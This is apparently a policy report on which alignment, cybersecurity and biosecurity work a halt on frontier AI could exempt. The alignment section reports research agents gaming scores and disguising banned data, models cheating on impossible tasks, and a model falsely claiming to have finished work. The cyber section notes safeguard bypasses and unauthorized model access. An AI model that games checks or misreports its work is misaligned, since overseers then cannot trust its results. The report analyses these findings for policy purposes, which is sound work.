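Theoretical alignment research needs hardly any computing power, so limits on training would not affect it. But it can also advance capabilities substantially. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A theorist studying why models learn what they do might find a comparable improvement.

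### Automated alignment research

The first argument for using AI agents is that there are too few human researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on Anthropic's April experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Carlsmith gives this shortage as one reason a halt should allow automated research.

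Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence of what agents can already do. They studied ten common failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to two days. Each agent repeatedly read earlier results, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

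For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, since the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150. But the agents were also much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

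Most of this work needed little computing power. About 1,600 half-hour training runs on one chip come to 800 chip-hours. By the treaty drafters' figures, it takes about 2,700 chip-hours on similar chips to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which supervision of a single run begins, so even all the runs together would have stayed below it. But the agents needed a model close to the frontier. A halt that allowed small experiments but shut down the strongest models would therefore leave the work to humans.

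These results only partly answer Scher and colleagues' doubts about whether early systems could solve the alignment problem or be trusted to try, because the agents had a score to improve. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why such success may not extend to the rest of the problem. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Deciding whether a laboratory result means a future model will be safe is a fuzzy task, and people are often wrong about such questions without realising it.

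Even loyal agents can mislead people about such questions. Developers train them to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are likely to be those that people miss. Agents with the same training may also make the same mistake many times. Suppose researchers start with a 50% probability that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten papers each present evidence that is twice as likely if the model is not doing so. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, it falls only to 33%. Someone who mistook the second case for the first would underestimate the probability by a factor of more than 300.

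There is also some evidence of dishonesty. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of their agents' attempts, most often an agent resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. A few agents tried to disguise banned training data. None of the methods they reported as successes came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Rates of dishonesty can be much higher when a task is impossible. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of cases.

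Automation may also help capability research more than alignment research. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* argues that developers can measure capability by results such as revenue and can recover from failed experiments, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgement and may allow no second chance. Chen and colleagues have a similar worry that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, whereas their own agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. Still, the two kinds of research have much in common. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* points out that many alignment tasks are ordinary software and machine-learning engineering.

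So it matters whether an exemption covers only the use of existing agents or also the training of better ones. Existing agents can work on well-defined failures in small models while people choose the problems and interpret the results. Bowkis and colleagues think that agents need further training before anyone can rely on them for the fuzzy parts of alignment. But an agent that is better at judging what an experiment shows would be a better researcher in any field, including capability research. A halt could allow the use of existing agents with fairly little spillover into capability research, but training better ones would require some of the frontier development that the halt was meant to stop.

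### Would research on frozen models stay relevant?

During a halt, researchers would study models that no longer change, hoping to learn about more capable ones. The evidence that this works is mixed. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method from the April experiment, which had closed 97% of the performance gap on chat tasks, closed 94% in mathematics but only 47% in coding. When the company tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company tested only one method, with a simple way of scoring, so this is weak evidence that the approach fails at scale.

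Chen and colleagues also tried using a weaker frontier model to correct a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The result is encouraging, but the two models were close in capability, and the test covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

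The value of studying frozen models also depends on the problem. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that will persist or get worse as models improve. In their data, more capable models tended to flatter users more and contained more knowledge that could help someone make weapons, but they were less likely to repeat common misconceptions. A project on misconceptions would therefore have a weaker claim to an exemption, because developers would probably make progress on that problem anyway once the halt ended.

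Some dangers may not exist yet in any model that researchers can study. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people can reliably test alignment methods only on systems weaker than humans, and bad behaviour in those systems is often easy to spot. A more capable system might recognise the tests or behave badly in ways that nobody had thought to look for, so studying today's models for longer would not settle whether a method still worked on that system.

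The research would be more useful if the first new model after the halt were only slightly more capable than the frozen ones. A long halt could make that less likely. Belrose calculates that if chips kept improving at their past rate, systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years, even without better software. A developer allowed to use all of that extra speed at once could build a model much more capable than any the research had covered.

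## Would defensive cybersecurity work with frontier AI lower risk on balance?

Much defensive cybersecurity work only requires running existing models, so it is less likely than alignment research to make AI more capable. The bigger danger is that attackers can use the same skills, and often the same results.

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as read another customer's records. Whoever finds one can report it to the software's maintainers, who write a patch, or correction, for users to install. But the finder can also write an exploit, a program that uses the mistake to break in. Even the patch helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the mistake, and users who haven't installed the patch are still exposed.

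Most computer break-ins are far too small to count as catastrophes under a risk allowance. Defensive work would qualify for an exemption mainly by protecting power grids, water supplies and similar systems, or AI developers' computers, from which a thief could steal a frontier model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the partners in its defence programme could affect more than 100 million people.

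### When does finding flaws lower risk?

A search for flaws lets defenders fix some of them, but it also produces a list of unfixed flaws that someone may leak or steal. Let *a* be the chance that attackers would have found a given flaw anyway, *f* the chance that users install a fix in time, and *l* the chance that the search reveals an unfixed flaw to attackers who would otherwise have missed it. Without the search, attackers can use the flaw with probability *a*. With the search, the probability is (1 − *f*)(*a* + (1 − *a*)*l*). The search therefore lowers risk if

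*l* < *af* / ((1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)).

The figures below are fictional except for 12%, the share of reported open-source flaws in Anthropic's programme that maintainers had patched by November 2026.

| Chance that attackers find the flaw anyway | Chance of a fix in time | The search lowers risk if the chance of a leak is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 12% | 14% |
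| 50% | 50% | 100% |

Even a small chance of a leak is enough to make the search for flaws harmful if attackers would find few of them on their own and repairs are slow. But if attackers would find half the flaws anyway and defenders fix half in time, the search helps even if leaks are very likely.

### Anthropic's restricted release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. TechInformed reports that the organisations with access include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as well as more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. In June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each new partner first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

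Outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the first day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes how a small group on a private Discord channel guessed the model's web address and reached it through a contractor's systems. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported later in April that the group still had access and had been using the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Careful vetting of the partners could not have prevented this, because the weak point was a contractor.

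Anthropic said in June that it would not make models of this class generally available until it had much stronger safeguards against misuse. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October, six months after the launch, the company merged Glasswing with its scheme for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access.

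### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI put more effort into checking who its users were and admitted far more of them. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company planned to expand its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Participants could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, an existing model that OpenAI had trained further for defensive work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* explains that this version refuses fewer legitimate security requests than the standard model. SecurityBrief UK names Bank of America, Cisco, Cloudflare and Goldman Sachs among the programme's supporters.

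Applicants verify their identity, and OpenAI monitors how they use the models. Members may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without authorisation. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Businesses and security professionals can apply through a scheme called Daybreak by providing additional identification and describing their work. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that these checks will not prevent all misuse.

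A wider programme protects more systems but creates more opportunities for leaks. Suppose, for illustration, that each participant has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model. The chance of at least one such leak in a year is 18% with 200 participants and 95% with 3,000. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools. At that scale, officials would have to assume that some attackers had access and rely on detecting them quickly. The company could still cut off a user it caught, but not someone who had copied the model itself.

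### How many flaws did people fix?

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Anyone can read this software's code, and volunteers often maintain it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the early figures for reports and patches.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
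|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws between the two dates, or about three a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to patch the remaining reported flaws, even if Anthropic found no more. The true pace may be somewhat faster, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But the dashboard counts a flaw as patched once a fix is available, whether or not users have installed it.

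Checking the candidates is slow too. Outside security firms reproduce each candidate and judge its severity before writing a report, although Anthropic sends some findings directly to maintainers without this check. By early October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

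Organisations that repair their own code have patched vulnerabilities much faster. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses also used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model available to the public, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The model's quality evidently mattered less than whether its user could change the code. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the dashboard omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products, so it understates the programme's benefits.

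The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had exploited only two. It also counted 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Attackers may have exploited so few of the flaws because they were of little use, or because defenders fixed them first. Either way, the low number gives little evidence of a large reduction in catastrophic risk so far.

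VulnCheck also questions how many of the findings are real. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. One project is a small sample, and maintainers and outside firms apply different standards. Still, a regulator should count repairs that maintainers accept and users install, because an applicant can report more findings without making anyone safer.

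Anthropic also had almost 33,000 candidate vulnerabilities that it had not reported by November. Anyone who stole that list would have a large head start on the maintainers.

### How long does the head start last?

Restricted access only helps while attackers lack a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai, a Chinese company, announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. It gave selected security partners access first and delayed the public release of the model's weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that the weights were then released, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so anyone can now download and run the model.

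Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but they acknowledge that the model can help defenders. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

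The timing fits a wider pattern. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that earlier downloadable models from 2026 trailed the best restricted ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government body CAISI, similarly found that the cyber capabilities of one of these downloadable models matched those of a model released four months earlier.

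As more people acquire capable models, someone else is more likely to find a flaw that Anthropic has reported. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore normally give maintainers 30 days, down from 90, to fix a serious flaw before publishing it (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). If there is a 50% chance that someone else finds a flaw within 90 days, and the chance is the same each day, there is a 21% chance within the first 30. But a shorter deadline lowers risk only if maintainers meet it, since publishing an unpatched flaw reveals it to attackers. Anthropic allows more time for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure, where a catastrophe is most likely.

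### What the strongest models can do

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of OpenAI's newest models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not planted a way in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

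The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A customer using the public version would find the same attack harder. OpenAI says that when it tested attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

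The result strengthens the case for letting defenders keep the strongest existing models during a halt. Someone who had tested this network only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have thought it much safer than it was. But the result also means that a leak of the stronger model would be more dangerous, particularly if the thief could remove its safeguards.

### Which defensive tasks help attackers least?

The ranking below is a judgement, starting with the task that favours defenders most.

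| Task | What attackers could gain | Would defenders need a new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving code correct | Clues from proofs that fail | No |
| Writing and installing patches | The location of the flaw on systems without the patch | No, though a better one might write more patches unaided |
| Monitoring networks | Practice at evading a copied monitor | No, unless attackers have a stronger model |
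| Finding flaws | The flaw itself, until users install a fix | No for most flaws; perhaps for the most subtle |
| Building working attacks for testing | A finished weapon | No, unless the test is meant to imitate a stronger model |

A machine-checkable proof is a mathematical argument that a program has a stated property for every input it covers. A separate program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Experts once needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse). *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs that would have made the property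 false.

Some of the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place, make up most of the vulnerabilities detailed on Anthropic's dashboard. But a proof covers only the property someone chose to state. One of the most serious flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections. The flaw, a mistake in checking certificates, would have let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website. A proof that the library had no memory errors would not have ruled it out.

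Proofs also ease the shortage of reviewers, because a computer can check them. People still have to decide which properties matter and whether the proof covers the software as users run it. Under a halt, the main advantage of proofs over patches and monitoring is that a correct proof remains true however capable attackers become.

Patching comes second because it removes a known danger, although once a patch is published, attackers race to exploit the flaw before users install the patch. Officials could reduce this risk by giving the patch to operators of critical systems before publishing it. Installing a patch that is already public gives attackers no new information, so the only exemption it should need is permission to run the model that helps with the work.

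Monitoring is also mostly defensive. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account. But a monitoring system needs access to private records, and anyone who took control of it could misuse that access. Officials could reduce this risk by letting the system raise alarms but not change anything on the network.

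Finding flaws helps attackers and defenders more equally, although some discoveries favour defenders. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) describes a search of 25 projects that found protections that had silently stopped working. Switching a protection back on is often easier than finding a way to exploit its absence. Such cases would be good candidates for an exemption, especially when the organisation that runs the search can fix them itself.

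Working exploits help defenders prove that a flaw is serious and find weaknesses that appear only when several flaws combine. But attackers who obtained these exploits would not have to develop their own. Officials could restrict exploit testing to isolated copies of a network and require testers to destroy the exploits afterwards. Requests for such testing would need much closer scrutiny than requests to write patches.

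### Should a halt allow training for defence?

Existing models can do most defensive cybersecurity work, so the case for training a new one is weak. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without advanced models like Mythos. A model that finds even more flaws would add to the backlog awaiting human review. One that could reliably review and patch code without human help would be more useful, but its coding skills would also help attackers and anyone trying to make AI more capable.

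A new generation of models can be much better at cyberattacks than the last. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group. Even if a developer trained the next model for defenders, it would create similar risks if it leaked.

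Smaller amounts of training also need scrutiny. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's ability to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, so training for defence can directly improve a model's ability to attack. Training a model to refuse fewer security requests, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber, can make it more useful to attackers without making it more capable. Such training could pass a capability-neutrality test and still raise the risk of misuse, so an effects test would have to count that as a direct risk, alongside any capability spillover.

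### Could defenders win eventually but lose first?

Even people who expect AI to make software much safer worry about the transition. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expects attackers to exploit flaws sooner after they are discovered, and to attack known but unpatched flaws more often. Anthropic also warns of new risks while people discover vulnerabilities quickly but patch them slowly. A catastrophe during this period would count fully against the allowance, even if software later became much safer.

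The usual reply is that attackers will acquire these abilities anyway. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from attackers "an unwinnable battle" and recommends improving security across government and business. The spread of GLM-5.3 supports this view, because a halt cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. By the calculation above, a defender's search is also worthwhile at a higher risk of leaks if attackers are more likely to find the flaws anyway.

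There is less evidence that attackers are already causing serious harm with these models. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. That is reassuring, but a month is short, and investigators often cannot tell which tools an attacker used.

A halt could also lengthen defenders' lead over attackers. Downloadable models now catch up with restricted ones within a few months because their developers keep training them. If everyone obeyed the halt, defenders could keep using the stronger restricted models while attackers had only downloadable ones, and the lead could last for years. Attackers might still narrow it by stealing a restricted model or further training a downloadable one. The draft treaty would permit some further training of existing models, so a regulator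 worried about cyberattacks might want a stricter limit on training in hacking skills.

If a developer outside the halt kept training, the lead would disappear and existing monitors might miss new attacks. This is the best argument for eventually training a stronger defensive model. But defenders could first use their current models to prove important code correct and patch known flaws.

Officials could make the transition safer by allowing laboratories to search for flaws only as fast as the flaws can be repaired. Anthropic already agrees on a sustainable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many reports. Under an exemption, a laboratory could scan a power company's software only after the company showed it could install urgent fixes within an agreed time. If the company fell behind, the laboratory would stop searching and help with the repairs.

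## Which biosecurity uses of AI would lower risk on balance?

A software company can send a patch to its users within hours, but a vaccine takes much longer because people have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions. Biology also matters more to a risk allowance than computer security does, because an engineered pandemic would clearly count as a catastrophe and most computer break-ins would not. These are strong reasons to exempt biosecurity work, but a mistaken exemption could do a lot of harm.

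### From air filters to pathogen forecasts

The table lists the uses by how much they would help an attacker, from least to most. The order is a judgement, based mainly on how much each use reveals about making a pathogen more dangerous.

| Use of AI | What an attacker could gain | Do defenders need a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Improving air filtration and protective equipment | Very little | No |
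| Screening DNA orders | Knowledge of what the screening misses | No |
| Detecting outbreaks from sequencing data | Knowledge of what the monitoring misses | Rarely, perhaps to interpret unusual findings |
| Designing vaccines and drugs | Insight into how a pathogen works, or a harmful molecule | Not for the design itself, but it helps with planning and analysis |
| Predicting how pathogens change | A forecast of which changes would be most dangerous | No, specialised models do this |

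Filters and masks remove particles from the air regardless of which pathogen they carry. AI could help engineers compare materials or plan a building's ventilation, and neither task requires data about pathogens.

Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and ask more questions when they find a match. AI makes this screening harder because a model can design a sequence that looks unfamiliar but has the same function as a dangerous one. Microsoft studied how well screening detects sequences disguised in this way. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) reports that Microsoft's team restricted access to some of the study's data and tools because they could also help someone evade screening.

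AI developers can help the screeners too. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a new screening method and a standard way of recording what an AI-designed sequence is meant to do, so that a DNA company doesn't have to guess. But better software does little if an attacker can order from a company that doesn't screen. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the new American rules cover only federally funded science, and that Congress would have to extend them to other customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies might adopt American requirements to keep selling in the United States. Wider screening would probably reduce risk more than a better model would, and it needs no exemption.

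Laboratories detect outbreaks by reading the genetic material in samples from patients or sewage and using software to look for anything unfamiliar or spreading fast. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in existing monitoring. They also want governments to get better at identifying who was behind an attack, which could deter attackers. As with screening, the danger is that someone who knows what the software looks for can try to evade it.

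Carter and Butchello explain that a tool that helps vaccine developers assess how deadly a new virus is, or how easily it spreads, could also help someone design a worse variant. Drug design has the same problem. A researcher whom Anthropic banned in May 2026 had used Claude to build a system for turning animal venoms into painkillers and other medicines, but the system could also have produced harmful compounds.

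Predicting how pathogens change comes last because a forecast that tells public health officials which changes to watch for could also give an attacker a set of goals. A forecast can still lower risk if only a few people receive it and they can act on it, for example by updating a vaccine.

### Narrow models can be the dangerous ones

People who want to stop general-purpose AI often treat narrow biological models as the safe alternative. In its *Summary* of Barnett and Scher's paper, MIRI expects narrow AI to keep helping with biological and medical problems during a moratorium. Some experts consulted for *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) also favour systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, because these systems don't plan and act on their own.

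This makes sense if the danger is loss of control, but it is a poor guide to misuse. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes Jassi Pannu, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who is less worried about ordinary chatbots than about models trained on data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. An exemption for any AI trained only on biology, like the one Yudkowsky once considered, would cover these models. The draft treaty's limits wouldn't reliably stop them either, because the limits depend on how much computation a model uses. A small model trained on this kind of data could be more dangerous than a large one trained on harmless proteins.

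General and specialised models also add to different dangers. In a discussion at Lawfare, Pannu and the law professor Doni Bloomfield distinguished between helping novices and raising the limit of what experts can do. A general model can explain a procedure to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, while a specialised model may let an expert design something nobody could have designed before. In August 2026, for instance, a Stanford team reported that it had used a specialised form of generative AI to design a synthetic virus.

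The distinction is weakening because general models can now operate specialised ones. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents could manage the first steps of using such tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. Agents are also starting to run laboratories. Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* a system in Shanghai that turns a request in ordinary language into an experiment on DNA. People still had to build the laboratory, restock it and deal with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved no cells or animals.

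Most of the five defensive uses could therefore continue without a frontier model. The best case for using one is in vaccine and drug research, which requires reading the literature, choosing experiments and interpreting the results. OpenAI has tested GPT-6.2 on one of these skills. According to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the company used 21 unpublished results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate, from a description of each experiment, how likely the result was to support a given hypothesis. A model that is good at this would save vaccine developers and attackers alike many failed experiments.

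### How much does AI help attackers?

The largest public laboratory trial found that AI gave novices little benefit. In the trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

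Only nine people finished, so the trial could have missed a real effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further in 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

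One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on practical skill, which text can't teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this explained only part of the gap. They reread participants' notebooks and conversations for one task, which began with a decision that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this decision right, but Rodriguez and colleagues counted 29, partly because the models had given bad advice. Twelve people went on to succeed, so the success rate for the practical work was up to 41%, compared with the 21% that the original count implied.

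If a 2026 model had given the right advice to all 60 people who attempted the task, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, but Rodriguez and colleagues confirm that 2026 models no longer make several of the old mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak also warn against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), since the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills.

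Turning these results into a probability of catastrophe is much harder. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, and they associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Five times is well above the range that Hong and colleagues considered plausible for 2025 models, but nobody has published a comparable trial of late-2026 models.

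A halt would make such trials more useful. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after developers had released better models. If the models stopped changing, officials could run one large trial and rely on the result for years, though they would have to allow for users becoming more skilled.

Trained scientists are a concern as well as novices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Two involved making viruses more dangerous to study them. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it estimates that Claude's help in one of the virus cases was mostly clerical. It also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed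 they were doing basic or defensive work. A purpose test is therefore even less reliable in biology than in software, since an applicant can honestly describe a project as defensive and be wrong.

Defensive research can also cause harm by accident. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will lead more people to do ambitious biological experiments, which will cause more accidents. An assessor should count accidents as a direct risk of any project that leads to laboratory experiments, whereas work on air filters and screening software adds hardly any such risk.

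There is much less evidence about how much AI helps defenders. Hong's and Zhang's teams both measured what novices could do, and a vaccine developer already has most of the skills that a novice lacks. An expert with a laboratory, a budget and colleagues may gain less from a general model than a novice does, or may gain more because they can act on its suggestions. Officials estimating the benefit of a vaccine project would rely largely on the applicant's forecast.

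### Benefits arrive late and leaks arrive early

Using fictional figures, suppose a laboratory wants to spend a year using a frontier model to design a vaccine against a whole family of viruses. There is a 10% chance that a dangerous method leaks at the start. A leak would add 0.04 percentage points of risk every year from then on, so the expected increase is 0.004 points a year. The vaccine has a 50% chance of working. Design, testing, manufacture and distribution take four years, after which a working vaccine would remove 0.02 points a year, so the expected reduction is 0.01 points a year.

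| Period assessed | Risk added | Risk removed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.004 | 0 | +0.004 |
| 4 years | 0.016 | 0 | +0.016 |
| 7 years | 0.028 | 0.030 | −0.002 |
| 10 years | 0.040 | 0.060 | −0.020 |

The project fails over one year and passes over ten. In general, let *a* be the expected risk added each year, *r* the expected reduction each year once people have the countermeasure, and *d* the delay before they have it. If *r* is greater than *a*, the project lowers total risk over any period longer than

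*rd* / (*r* − *a*).

The break-even point here is 6.7 years. The fictional halt has seven years left, so the vaccine project narrowly passes, and one more year of delay would make it fail. Cutting the delay to two years would lower the break-even point to 3.3 years. Officials could therefore approve such projects only if someone has already paid for the trials and factories, because even a good design adds risk without reducing any if nobody manufactures it.

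Approving a project for only a few months at a time would limit the harm from a failing interpretability project, but it would help less with the vaccine project. If officials cancelled the vaccine work after a year, any leaked method would remain in circulation. The expected addition to risk over ten years would still be 0.040 points, with no vaccine to offset it.

Air filters also take time to make and install. But *a* is close to zero for work on filters, so the project lowers risk almost as soon as people start using them.

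### Who gets access?

Carter and Butchello propose four levels of risk for biological AI tools. The rules are stricter for users who want a copy of the model than for those who use it on the developer's computers, where the developer can monitor what they do.

| Risk level | Who may have a copy | Who may use it on the developer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified users with a suitable affiliation | Anyone |
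| 3, medium | The same, if they have a reason to use it | Identified users with a suitable affiliation |
| 4, high | The same, if they have a specific project that needs it | The same, if they have a reason to use it |

A tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact would be at level 1. A model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens, and checked against new laboratory results, would be at level 4. The developer might check a user's email address and employer for the lower levels, and ask for more as the level rises, first government identification and publications, then grant documents or a colleague who can confirm the project. These checks favour well-known institutions in rich countries, so Carter and Butchello want developers to be flexible about what counts as evidence.

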